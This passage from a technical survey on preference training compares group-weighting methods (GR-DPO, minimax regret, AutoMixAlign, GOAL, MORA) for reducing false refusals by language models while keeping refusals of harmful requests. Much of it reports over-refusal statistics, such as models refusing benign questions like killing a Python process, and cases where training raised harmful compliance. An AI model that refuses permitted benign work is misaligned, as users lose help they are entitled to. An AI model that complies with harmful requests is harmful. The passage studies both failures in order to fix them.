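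A developer could multiply the harmful loss by a cost ratio before comparing the groups. But a ratio of 4 gives $s=0.67$, whereas a weighted sum with the same ratio gives 0.8. To reach 0.8, the multiplier would have to be 16. The method would then depend on a chosen number that is harder to interpret than a weight.

The case for equal losses is stronger when the groups are people with equal claims to good service, as in Ramesh and colleagues' experiment with five countries. Refusal groups are kinds of prompts, and one person may send all of them. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) also shows that noisier labels can raise a group's lowest attainable loss, so groups with equal losses may not have equal room for improvement.

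Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for requirements that aren't negotiable and weighted sums for preferences. Anyone can check whether a model meets a stated limit, and relaxing the limit is a visible decision, whereas lowering a weight can have the same effect but look like routine tuning. This partly answers the argument that weights make a developer's judgement open to dispute, since other people can see a weight but may not know how much harm it allows. Ramirez and colleagues also concede that when no clear threshold exists, a limit can set a sharper cutoff than the problem warrants.

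That distinction suggests treating the two refusal errors differently. A developer may have a policy or legal reason to limit harmful compliance, but a maximum rate of false refusals is usually a matter of preference. A limit on harmful compliance and a weight on false refusals would reflect this better than equal losses.

The developer would still need to check how much the limit raises the benign-sensitive loss. In the original example, tightening the cap on harmful loss from 0.04 to 0.01 raises the benign-sensitive loss from 0.64 to 0.81 and the multiplier from 4 to 9. A developer who thinks harmful loss is only five times as serious as benign-sensitive loss would have a reason to reconsider the tighter cap.

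## Whether the group with the highest loss is the one that needs help

GR-DPO gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss, which makes sense if more training would lower that loss. But part of a group's loss may come from noise in its labels, which training can't remove. A group with noisy labels can then keep most of the weight without improving, while the model gets worse on the other groups.

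### Loss that training can't remove

Suppose eight out of ten annotators think a model should answer a borderline chemistry question and two think it should refuse. No model can agree with all ten. If a share $\alpha$ of annotators prefer one response, the lowest average DPO loss that any model can reach on that pair is

$$-\alpha\log\alpha-(1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha).$$

This is 0.50 for a split of eight to two. For an even split it is 0.69, the same as before training.

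Annotators also disagree when two responses are nearly equal in quality. This is most likely for ordinary prompts, where both responses may be helpful answers, whereas a pair for a clearly harmful prompt usually contrasts a refusal with compliance. The invented figures below assume the same level of agreement on every pair in a group:

| Prompt group | Annotators who agree | Lowest attainable loss | Current loss | Excess loss |
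|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Clearly harmful | 99% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Benign-sensitive | 95% | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Excess loss is a group's loss minus the lowest loss attainable on that group. GR-DPO would raise the weight of the ordinary group, although training could lower that group's loss by only 0.02 and could lower the benign-sensitive group's loss by much more.

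These minimums apply to an average over many judgements. If each pair has only one label, a large network could memorize the labels, including the wrong ones, and bring the training loss close to zero. But preference training often makes only a few passes over the data, so a noisy group may still have a high loss when training ends.

*Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the same failure when group DRO trains one model on several tasks. Tasks with noisy labels keep a high loss, so group DRO gives them too much weight, and performance on the other tasks falls.

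Noise of this kind does little harm when a developer minimizes an ordinary average. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) explains why for squared error. The loss is the model's squared distance from the true average label plus the variance of the labels around that average. The variance doesn't depend on the model, so minimizing the sum also minimizes the distance. But the variance can differ between groups, so one group's loss may be higher than another's partly because its labels are noisier. Fixed group weights avoid this problem because the variance only adds a constant to each group's loss, which doesn't change the gradient.

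### Minimizing the worst excess loss

Write $\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$ for the loss of model $\pi$ on group $g$, and $\mathcal{L}_g^*$ for the lowest loss that any available model could reach on that group alone. Agarwal and Zhang propose to minimize the largest difference between the two:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_g \; \big[\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)-\mathcal{L}_g^*\big].$$

They call the difference regret and the objective minimax regret. Regret is another name for excess loss.

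They show with a small example how far the two objectives can diverge. One group always produces the number 0.1. The other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average is 0.5. A learner has to choose a single estimate for both averages, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error:

| Estimate | Loss, constant group | Loss, random group | Highest loss | Highest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
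| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Worst-group training selects 0.6 because its highest group loss is lower than that of 0.3. The estimate 0.6 is only 0.1 from the average of the random group but 0.5 from that of the constant group, which a learner could predict much better. Minimax regret selects 0.3, which is within 0.2 of both averages. The random group has a loss of at least 0.25 whatever the estimate, and this unavoidable loss determines which estimate worst-group training selects.

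Minimax regret can also lead to a poor choice. In another example, adapted slightly from Agarwal and Zhang, one model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90 on two groups, a second has losses of 0.51 and 0.40, and a third has losses of 0 and 1. The lowest attainable losses are therefore 0 and 0.40, and the three models' highest excess losses are 0.50, 0.51 and 0.60. Minimax regret selects the first model, although its loss is only 0.01 lower than the second model's on one group and 0.50 higher on the other. Worst-group loss selects the second model, which seems the better choice.

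For refusals, the lowest attainable loss on a group may come from a model that nobody would deploy. A model trained only on clearly harmful prompts could reach a very low loss on them by refusing everything. Minimax regret would then compare the loss on harmful prompts with a level that may be out of reach for any useful model.

### The refusal example with disagreement added

Return to the one-parameter example, in which a tendency $s$ to refuse suspicious wording gives a loss of $(1-s)^2$ on clearly harmful prompts and $s^2$ on benign-sensitive ones, and worst-group training chooses $s=0.5$. Now suppose annotators disagree about the benign-sensitive prompts, which adds 0.25 to that group's loss at every value of $s$. Worst-group training still makes the two losses equal:

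$$(1-s)^2=s^2+0.25, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s=0.375.$$

The loss on harmful prompts rises from 0.25 to 0.39, and the weight of the benign-sensitive group at the solution rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The model becomes more willing to comply with harmful requests only because annotators disagree about harmless ones. Minimizing the worst excess loss instead subtracts the added 0.25 before comparing the groups, so $s$ stays at 0.5.

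With an unavoidable loss of $c$ on the benign-sensitive group, worst-group training sets $s=(1-c)/2$. At $c=1$, that group has all the weight and the model answers every harmful request. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, warn that training can collapse this way, serving one group with a large unavoidable loss regardless of how the model performs on the rest. Noise on the harmful group has the opposite effect. If it added 0.25 to that group's loss alone, $s$ would rise to 0.625 and false refusals would increase.

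The noise would not change the result of a fixed weighted sum or of a limit on harmful loss. However, if a developer also required the benign-sensitive loss to stay below 0.25, that requirement would be impossible to meet.

### Estimating the lowest attainable loss

A developer doesn't know the lowest attainable loss in advance. The simplest way to estimate it is to train a separate model on each group. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, analyze this approach and a version that trains the separate models alongside the main one, so that a developer can stop training at any time. They prove that early errors in the estimates have little effect on the final result if the losses are convex.

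He and colleagues avoid the extra models by using the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate how far it is above its minimum. This works because a loss is roughly bowl-shaped near a minimum. With one parameter, a slope of 0.2 and a curvature of 0.5, the minimum is $0.2^2/(2\times0.5)=0.04$ below the current loss. Computing curvature exactly takes too much computation for a large network, so they approximate it from the size of past gradients, which takes little. However, the estimate is for a nearby minimum, which may not be the lowest one.

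### How AutoMixAlign sets the data mix

Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, use excess loss in DPO. Their groups are tasks, such as helpfulness, coding and harmlessness, each with its own preference dataset. The method has four parts:

1. Train a specialist model on each task with ordinary DPO.
2. Record each specialist's loss on every pair in its own dataset.
3. Train one general model, and calculate how far its loss on each pair exceeds the specialist's. Count the difference as zero if the general model does better.
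4. Give more weight to tasks with a higher average excess, and repeat the third and fourth parts throughout training.

With $\theta_i$ for the specialist's parameters on task $i$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_i \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_i|}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{D}_i}\max\big(\ell(\theta,z)-\ell(\theta_i,z),\,0\big).$$

Suppose the general model has losses of 0.7 and 0.1 on two pairs, and the specialist has 0.5 and 0.3. The differences are 0.2 and -0.2. The cutoff raises the second to 0, so the average excess is 0.1. Without the cutoff, the two differences would cancel and the average would be 0. The cutoff also stops training on pairs where the general model already matches the specialist, which limits overfitting.

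Corrado and colleagues offer two ways to apply the weights. AMA-R samples every task equally and multiplies each task's loss by its weight, which grows exponentially with the excess loss, as in GR-DPO. AMA-S uses the weights as sampling probabilities, so it draws more pairs from tasks with higher excess loss. Both versions also give every task a small equal share of the weight, which keeps each weight above 3% when there are three tasks. In a run on helpfulness and coding, AMA-S first drew more from the helpfulness data, where the excess loss was higher, then moved back toward coding as the gap closed.

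Training the specialists doubles the number of training steps compared with ordinary DPO, however many tasks there are, because each specialist trains only on its own data.

### What AutoMixAlign achieved on harmlessness

Corrado and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B, an open model, in three experiments. The one closest to the refusal problem combined a general helpfulness dataset with harmlessness preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF. Harmlessness was the share of non-toxic responses on Toxigen, a test built around hate speech. The other columns give scores for following instructions (IFEval) and general helpfulness (AlpacaEval):

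| Method | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Non-toxic, Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.30 | 8.64 | 51.60 |
| Helpfulness specialist | 42.51 | 17.59 | 36.10 |
| Harmlessness specialist | 29.02 | 6.66 | 100.00 |
| Ordinary DPO on all data | 41.22 | 6.90 | 99.99 |
| DPO with equal sampling | 44.18 | 15.51 | 99.93 |
| Average of the specialists' parameters | 39.37 | 12.21 | 99.96 |
| AMA-R | 44.55 | 16.21 | 99.74 |
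| AMA-S | 44.55 | 16.88 | 99.99 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary DPO came from sampling the two datasets equally. Across the three tests, equal sampling raised the average score from 49.4 to 53.2, and AMA-S raised it only to 53.8. Ramesh and colleagues found the same pattern in their synthetic experiments when groups differed only in size.

Adaptive weights made more difference when coding was a third task. AMA-R averaged 54.4 over five tests, compared with 51.0 for ordinary DPO and 45.0 for equal sampling, which damaged the model's coding. But only 95.9% of AMA-R's responses were non-toxic, compared with 99.9% for ordinary DPO, and a developer might not accept that increase in toxicity for the gains in helpfulness and coding.

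Even here, weights that change during training may not be necessary. Corrado and colleagues also ran AMA-R with fixed weights, set to the average weights from an adaptive run of AMA-S. It scored 54.1, almost as much as with adaptive weights. AMA-S scored 50.7 with fixed weights and 53.2 with adaptive weights. They evaluated one model per method, so chance could explain some of these differences.

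Corrado and colleagues included no baseline that sets its weights by raw loss, as GR-DPO does, so their results don't show that subtracting the specialists' losses helped. They also didn't measure false refusals, which matters because a model that refused every prompt would probably do very well on Toxigen. The harmlessness specialist got a perfect score but was less helpful than the starting model.

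The specialists' losses may also underestimate unavoidable loss, because they are measured on the same pairs the specialists trained on. If a specialist memorizes a wrong label in its three passes over the data, its loss on that pair will be low. The general model's higher loss then counts as room for improvement, although the model would learn nothing useful from the pair. Measuring the lowest attainable loss on held-out pairs would avoid this, but it would give one figure per group instead of one per pair.

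### A low preference loss can hide wrong refusals

Even a perfect estimate of excess loss would not show which response the model gives. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the preferred response than to the rejected one. On one standard dataset, four preference-tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, scored between 40% and 42%. Preferred responses are often longer, and longer responses have lower probabilities, but correcting for length raised the scores only to 53% or 54%.

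They trace much of the problem to the reference model. Write $O_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's odds on the preferred response, which are its probability divided by that of the rejected one. If a share $\alpha$ of annotators prefer that response, perfect training would change the odds to

$$O^* = O_{\text{ref}}\cdot\Big(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/\beta}.$$

In the earlier example, the reference model is a thousand times as likely to refuse the Python-process question as to give a particular answer. With $\beta=0.1$, if 80% of annotators prefer the answer, perfect training multiplies its odds by about a million, making it far more likely than the refusal. If only 60% prefer it, the factor is 58, so the refusal remains 17 times as likely as the answer, even though most annotators rejected the refusal and the excess loss is zero.

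Real training falls well short of this ideal. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking, even when it lowers the loss. They also found that ranking accuracy and win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the model's own responses, rise together only while the model stays close to its reference. Later in training, one tends to fall as the other rises. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) plots DPO loss against win rate and finds pairs of models where the model with the lower loss also has the lower win rate.

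The most serious evidence comes from *Unintentional Unalignment*, in which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe prompts. The loss fell, but so did the refusal rate, from 74.4% to 33.4%. The DPO loss falls when the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, even if both become less likely. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be harmful.

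Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. This effect is strongest when the model represents the two responses similarly. In their refusal experiment, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so training often lowered the probability of refusing in general. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented the drop in refusals.

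This failure is dangerous for any method that sets weights by loss. As the loss on the harmful group fell, GR-DPO would move weight to other groups even while the model was becoming more willing to help with harmful requests. Subtracting a fixed minimum from the loss would not prevent this. Corrado and colleagues choose which saved version of a model to keep by its ranking accuracy instead of its loss, partly because losses on different tasks have different scales. For refusals, a developer could also set the group weights by error rates on generated responses, while still updating the model with the DPO loss.

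### Two groups, three or many

Which group has the highest loss also depends on how the developer draws the groups. In the invented training set of 10,000 pairs, the benign-sensitive loss was 0.90, the ordinary loss 0.30 and the harmful loss 0.20. If the developer uses only two groups, harmful and harmless, the 100 benign-sensitive pairs join 9,000 ordinary ones in a group with a loss of 0.31. That group gets more weight, but about 99% of its pairs are ordinary. If the developer instead combines benign-sensitive and harmful prompts in one "sensitive" group, its loss is 0.27. The ordinary group then has the highest loss, so training shifts weight away from the benign-sensitive prompts, which need it most.

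Using three groups reveals the problem only if annotators can tell which prompts belong in the middle one. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, labels prompts and responses as safe, sensitive or harmful. Annotators agreed strongly on the safe and harmful classes but much less on the sensitive one, which they often confused with the other two. Part of this disagreement comes from the labelling rule, which also assigns "sensitive" when no label has a majority. A developer who used a similar rule would create a group with a high unavoidable loss, and GR-DPO would give that group extra weight because of it.

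Dividing prompts into many groups, one for each topic, could reveal failures that would be missed with three groups, such as refusals of benign biology questions. It could also protect topics that the developer left out. Mo and colleagues treat the observed groups as a sample from a larger population, and extend their guarantee to unseen groups that the observed ones approximate well.

However, splitting a group changes the balance of training. If a developer divides the benign-sensitive prompts into ten topics and starts with equal weights, those topics begin with 83% of the weight and the harmful group with 8%. The adaptive updates may correct this, but training can end before they do. Corrado and colleagues tested an extreme case with one harmlessness task and ten identical copies of a small coding task. AMA-R, which samples every task equally, drew about 9% of its pairs from the harmlessness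 data and reached at most 90% non-toxic responses. AMA-S, which could sample more of that data, quickly reached nearly 100%.

Minimax regret also takes more computation as the number of groups grows, because it needs the minimum loss for each one. Hastings and colleagues propose a method that reaches the same solution for squared error without calculating those minimums. It trains an adversary to find patterns in the model's remaining errors. Random noise has no pattern to find, so it doesn't get extra weight. They tested the method on synthetic data and the celebrity photographs, and it is unclear how well it would work with the DPO loss.

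### Prompts with the wrong label

Labels are least reliable for difficult prompts, which matter most here. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) selected 1,275 difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset, and had people relabel them. The new labels matched the original ones for only 72% of the prompts. Where more than one person labelled a prompt, their agreement on whether it was harmful had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

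These figures overstate the error rate in the dataset as a whole because Ferrao and colleagues chose prompts that a classifier rated as 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. Of these, 70% were adversarial prompts, written to disguise their purpose. But a developer building a benign-sensitive group would also look for prompts near the boundary between benign and harmful.

A few wrong labels can change a small group's weight considerably. Suppose a group has 100 benign-sensitive pairs, and the model has a loss of 0.30 on 90 of them. The other ten are actually harmful prompts for which an annotator mistakenly preferred an answer. The model correctly favors refusal on those ten, so its loss on each is 3.0. They raise the group's average loss from 0.30 to 0.57, which increases the group's weight and pushes the model to comply with the ten harmful requests. The same ten mistakes among 9,000 ordinary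 pairs would raise that group's average by only 0.003.

The group label can also be wrong while the preference is right. If the Python-process question is in the harmful group with a helpful answer as its preferred response, a model that refuses it raises that group's loss. GR-DPO then gives more weight to the whole group. Nearly all the other pairs in the group teach the model to refuse, so an error caused by excessive refusal leads to more training in refusal.

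Excess loss offers some protection against random labeling mistakes, because a specialist that can't predict them will have a higher loss too. But if annotators make a consistent mistake, such as labeling every prompt containing "kill" as harmful, a specialist can learn that rule and reach a low loss. The general model's higher loss on those prompts then looks like room for improvement, and training teaches it to refuse the Python question.

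### Policies that disagree on what is harmful

Some disagreements between annotators are not mistakes. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) explain that annotators can disagree because they misunderstand the task, because the policy is ambiguous, or because they hold different values. They asked five language models to label responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances as safe or unsafe. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses.

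In a separate set of human ratings, Oesterling and colleagues found that some people had marked a conversation as unsafe because the user asked for something harmful, even though the model had responded safely. If a developer built preference pairs from such ratings, a correct refusal could count as an unsafe response. Better instructions for raters would fix this, but an ambiguous policy needs rewriting, and a conflict of values needs a decision about whose view to follow. Oesterling and colleagues criticize majority voting because it treats these three causes of disagreement alike.

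Developers can't use group weights to make that decision either, and the weights depend on how the data is grouped. Suppose two companies label the same chemistry questions, one preferring refusals and the other answers. If each company's labels form a group, a model trained only on one group can reach a loss near zero on it. A shared model can't satisfy both, and the best it can do for the worse-off group is to learn no preference, with a loss of 0.69 on each. Both groups then have an excess loss, measured above the lowest attainable loss, of 0.69, and they would hold all the weight as long as every other group had a lower excess. If the developer combines the two sets into one group, the annotators disagree just as much, but the lowest attainable loss is now 0.69, so the excess loss is zero and the disputed questions get no weight.

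GR-DPO doesn't subtract the minimum, so it would concentrate on the disputed questions under either arrangement. A developer can avoid this by choosing one policy and relabeling the questions before training.

### Noisy estimates for small groups

When groups are small, one may have the highest measured loss only by chance. Suppose a developer splits the 100 benign-sensitive pairs into ten topics with ten pairs each. Every topic has a true average loss of 0.40, and losses on individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are roughly normal, the highest of the ten measured averages will be about 0.64. With 1,000 pairs per topic, it would be about 0.42. More training steps don't remove this error because they use the same pairs, so training would keep giving extra weight to a topic that is no harder than the rest.

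Excess loss is also harder to estimate for small groups. A specialist model can easily memorize ten pairs, which brings its loss close to zero and makes the general model's excess loss look larger than it is. The smallest topics could then get the most weight.

Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by scaling each group's excess loss according to how much data it has. For smooth convex losses and under suitable conditions, their bound on a group's excess loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size. A topic with 100 pairs therefore has a bound ten times as large as one with 10,000, but the small topic doesn't weaken the guarantee for the larger one. In TPO, by contrast, the smallest group determines the whole bound. The small topic still needs more data. Collecting several judgements on each existing pair would show how much of the topic's loss comes from disagreement,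 but finding out whether the model handles the topic well requires new prompts.

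## Whether reweighting can remove false refusals at all

Group weights, constraints and fixed sums can work only if some balance of the existing training pairs would produce a model that answers the question about killing a Python process and refuses the question about killing a person. Some researchers doubt that such a balance exists. They trace false refusals to examples missing from the training data, or to the way a model represents prompts internally, and reweighting changes neither directly. On this view, developers should write new examples or change the training updates.

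### Results from image and text classifiers

Early experiments with group DRO give the doubters some support. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to fit nearly every example, group DRO did no better than ordinary training on the celebrity photographs, and it raised worst-group accuracy on the sentence pairs by only 0.7 points. Only the bird photographs showed a clear gain, from 60.0% to 76.9%. A network that fits every example has almost no training loss in any group, so group DRO has little to correct.

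The method worked much better when a strong penalty on large parameters kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% on the celebrity dataset and 84.6% on the bird dataset. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 37.8% and 21.3%, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the gain.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested whether adaptive weights were necessary. One alternative discarded examples until every group was the size of the smallest, then trained as usual. Its worst-group accuracy was about 89% on the birds and 86% on the celebrities, compared with about 87% for group DRO on both. Group DRO was clearly better only on the sentence pairs, at about 78% compared with 69%, and inverse-size weighting had failed on that same task for Sagawa and colleagues.

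Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) explain why weights may stop mattering in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss. Take a linear model with more parameters than training examples, and train it on squared error with a positive weight $q_i$ on each example. Every gradient step moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

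$$\sum_i q_i\,(y_i - \theta^\top x_i)\,x_i.$$

Whatever the weights, training can move the parameters only along linear combinations of the training inputs $x_i$. If those inputs are linearly independent, exactly one reachable point fits all the examples, and training ends there under any fixed positive weights, which change only the path it takes. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to weights that converge during training, to very wide networks, and to classification losses, where the parameters grow without limit but converge to the same direction regardless of the weights. Regularization can change this result only if it is strong enough to keep the model from fitting its training data.

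For a log-linear policy, DPO is a classification problem of this kind, since its margin is linear in the parameters. But preference training often stops after one or two passes over the data, long before the limit in the theorem. At the first step every margin is zero, so DPO scales every pair's gradient by the same factor, one half. The update then follows the group-weighted average of these gradients, and the weights have their full effect. Short preference training therefore resembles the early-stopped networks, on which group DRO worked, more than the fully trained ones.

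A small group may be an exception. Suppose a developer samples the three groups of the invented dataset equally for 10,000 draws, the same number as in one ordinary pass. Training would use each benign-sensitive pair about 33 times and each ordinary pair about 0.4 times on average. With that much repetition, the model might memorize the 100 benign-sensitive prompts, and extra weight would then do little to reduce false refusals on new ones. DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't prevent this memorization when each pair has a single label. In the TPO experiments, too, group reweighting alone made little difference to the worst group.

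### Harmless wording in harmful prompts

One explanation for false refusals is that most of the words in harmful training prompts are harmless, but training associates the whole prompt with refusal. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, also contains "Can you help me" and "create a video". Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues refusal triggers. As described earlier, a model they trained only on harmful prompts refused every cleaned-up version of those prompts.

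The experiments also varied the weights. With a weight of 0.2 on the harmful loss and 0.8 on the loss for benign instructions, the model still refused 71.4% of the cleaned-up prompts. It also refused 70.6% of close paraphrases and 45.4% of looser versions that could drop several details. Weighting the benign data heavily therefore left most of these refusals in place.

Their remedy changes the benign data. They trained models on harmful prompts together with either about 22,000 general instructions from a dataset called Alpaca or 248 benign examples built from the triggers. The table shows results for two models that started without safety training, with keyword matching used to detect refusals. Koala contains general user requests, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and HEx-PHI contains harmful requests:

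| Model | Benign training data | Refusals, Koala | Refusals, GSM8K | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | Harmful compliance, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | No safety training | 5.0% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 84.6% |
| | Alpaca | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| | Trigger-based | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | No safety training | 3.3% | 0.0% | 10.4% | 87.9% |
| | Alpaca | 43.3% | 30.4% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
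| | Trigger-based | 15.0% | 0.0% | 51.6% | 3.6% |

A few hundred well-chosen examples reduced false refusals far more than a dataset about 90 times as large, with a small loss of safety. The benign examples worked better when they closely resembled the harmful prompts; when Xue and colleagues built them from looser rewrites of the triggers, refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to between 54% and 61%.

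The Alpaca baseline looks weak, however. It is hard to see why a model trained on thousands of ordinary instructions would refuse 96% of school mathematics problems, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Even with the new data, both models still refused more than half of OR-Bench-Hard, several times as much as before safety training, although Xue and colleagues write that refusals fell below their starting level.

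### Refusal templates and combined requests

A related explanation is that helpfulness data and safety data are kept separate. If a model should help with every prompt in one dataset and refuse almost every prompt in the other, it can do well on the second by repeating a stock refusal. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that models learn "low-information refusal templates" this way, and that no weighting of the two datasets fixes it.

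In one study, researchers sampled up to 64 responses to each prompt in a safety dataset. More than 30% of the responses got the lowest score on a five-point helpfulness scale, and sampling 64 instead of 16 barely changed the distribution. The researchers then trained a version of Llama 3 on the best and worst of these responses together with helpfulness data. However many responses they sampled, the share of harmless responses stayed above 99% and the win rate for helpfulness stayed between 53% and 55%. They conclude that the prompts themselves limit how helpful a safe response can be.

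Their method, MORA, therefore rewrites the prompts:

1. It finds safety prompts on which the model's responses score poorly for helpfulness.
2. A language model merges each one with a request from the helpfulness data, in several versions.
3. The model being trained answers each version many times, and MORA keeps the versions that draw both safe and unsafe responses.
4. The preferred response is the most helpful safe one, and the rejected response is the least helpful unsafe one. MORA uses the version with the largest gap in helpfulness between them.

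A merged prompt might ask both how to kill a frozen program and how to hurt a colleague. A stock refusal would score worse than a response that answers the first question and declines the second.

Huang and colleagues replaced the safety data with 5,856 such examples. In a test with mixed helpfulness and safety data, MORA produced harmless responses 96.5% of the time and had a helpfulness win rate of 79.1%. A method that selected better response pairs for the original prompts scored 94.0% and 70.1%, and ordinary DPO scored 56.2% and 71.1%.

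These results support rewriting prompts, but they provide little evidence about false refusals. The helpfulness test consists mostly of ordinary prompts, and the main results include no test of benign-sensitive ones. Huang and colleagues also didn't count stock refusals. A low helpfulness score on a harmful prompt may just mean that the model correctly refused.

### How one group's training changes another

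Explanations based on the model's internals start from the fact that the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Let $m(x)$ be the log-probability of refusing prompt $x$ minus the log-probability of answering it. DPO on a clearly harmful prompt moves the parameters along the gradient of $m$ for that prompt, while DPO on a benign-sensitive prompt moves them against the gradient of $m$ for the benign-sensitive prompt.

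Suppose both gradients have length 1 and their inner product is $c$, which is near 1 if the model treats the two prompts almost alike. With weight $\alpha$ on the harmful prompt and $1-\alpha$ on the benign-sensitive one, a small step changes the two refusal tendencies in proportion to

$$\Delta m_{\text{harm}} = \alpha - (1-\alpha)c, \qquad \Delta m_{\text{ben}} = \alpha c - (1-\alpha).$$

The developer wants the first to be positive and the second negative, which requires

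$$\frac{c}{1+c} < \alpha < \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

If $c=0.6$, any harmful weight $\alpha$ between 0.375 and 0.625 improves both groups. In the invented dataset, harmful pairs outnumber benign-sensitive ones nine to one. If these were the only two groups, $\alpha$ would be 0.9 and the benign-sensitive change would be $+0.44$, so the model would become more likely to refuse the Python question even though it trains on the correct answer. Equal weights would give changes of $+0.2$ for the harmful group and $-0.2$ for the benign-sensitive group.

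Reweighting can therefore correct the direction of training, but it can't remove the interference. At $c=0.95$, the range of weights that moves both tendencies the right way narrows to 0.487–0.513. With equal weights, each tendency moves by only 0.025, compared with 0.5 if the gradients were at right angles. Faster progress requires a smaller $c$, which depends on how the model represents the prompts.

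Chen and colleagues measured this kind of interference in Llama 2 and Gemma models using supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of a reference response and has no rejected one. They checked benign-sensitive prompts held out of training for a condition that guarantees a small training step on harmful prompts will make refusing them relatively more likely. The condition held in about three quarters of the checks, ranging from 70% to 84% across models and stages of training. The predicted changes correlated only modestly with the changes after a full-sized step, at 0.24 to 0.37, so interference seems to be one cause among several.

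They also found that refusal gradients lie largely along a few shared directions. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten directions accounted for 78% of the squared length of the gradients from harmful prompts paired with refusals, compared with 29% for benign prompts paired with helpful answers. Pairing those benign prompts with the same refusals raised their share to 57%. Both the repetitive refusals and the harmful prompts therefore contribute to the pattern. The effect of the refusals lends some support to Huang and colleagues' argument about templates.

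A simple classifier that read the model's internal state distinguished harmful from benign-sensitive prompts best at layer 13 of 32, where it scored 0.86 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). By layer 29 its score had fallen to 0.68. Much of the information needed to tell the prompts apart is present midway through the network but is harder to extract near the output.

### Less weight on harmful prompts

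GOAL, Chen and colleagues' method, changes fine-tuning in two ways. It removes the part of each benign-sensitive gradient that lies along the ten shared refusal directions, and it adds a loss that pushes the representations of harmful and benign-sensitive prompts apart. The training set has only 500 examples: 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 benign-sensitive.

They also tried the simpler remedy of giving harmful examples less weight, which is the closest published test of reweighting for this problem. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first column averages compliance over five sets of benign-sensitive prompts, and the last two give the share of safe responses on JailbreakBench and on a collection of four other harm tests:

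| Training | Compliance, five-test average | Compliance, OR-Bench-Hard | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe, four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 26.5% | 96% | 99.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.5% | 66.0% | 96% | 97.9% |
| Harmful weight 0.75 | 86.9% | 67.6% | 91% | 93.6% |
| Harmful weight 0.5 | 87.5% | 68.6% | 86% | 87.8% |
| Gradient removal only | 87.4% | 72.0% | 95% | 98.1% |
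| Full GOAL | 90.9% | 77.0% | 96% | 98.6% |

Halving the harmful weight raised average compliance by two percentage points and lowered both safety scores by about ten. Removing part of the gradient gave the same average compliance with almost no loss of safety. This is good evidence that changing the updates can achieve a balance of compliance and safety that lowering the harmful weight can't.

Chen and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence against worst-group training, because its fixed lower weight on harmful examples can't change when safety deteriorates. GR-DPO would raise the harmful group's weight again as its loss rose. Chen and colleagues also didn't try raising the weight of the benign-sensitive examples alone. Lowering the harmful weight also increased the relative influence of the 200 ordinary examples, which the model already answered.

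The largest improvement in the table came from ordinary fine-tuning on correctly labelled examples, which raised average compliance by 24 points. GOAL added another 5. Some of the training prompts came from the same benchmarks as the tests, but compliance also rose by about 16 points on the two benchmarks that supplied no training prompts.

Llama 2 refused unusually often, so there was much to correct. On the newer Qwen3-8B, average compliance was 92.7% before training, 93.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 95.3% with GOAL. On OR-Bench-Hard, GOAL was only 0.2 points ahead of ordinary fine-tuning.

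### When more weight makes the preferred response less likely

Removing part of a gradient that teaches the model to answer could make it answer more often because, according to Chen and colleagues, the removed part often raises the probability of a refusal more than that of the answer. The condition for this held for 70% to 76% of the benign-sensitive prompts they checked.

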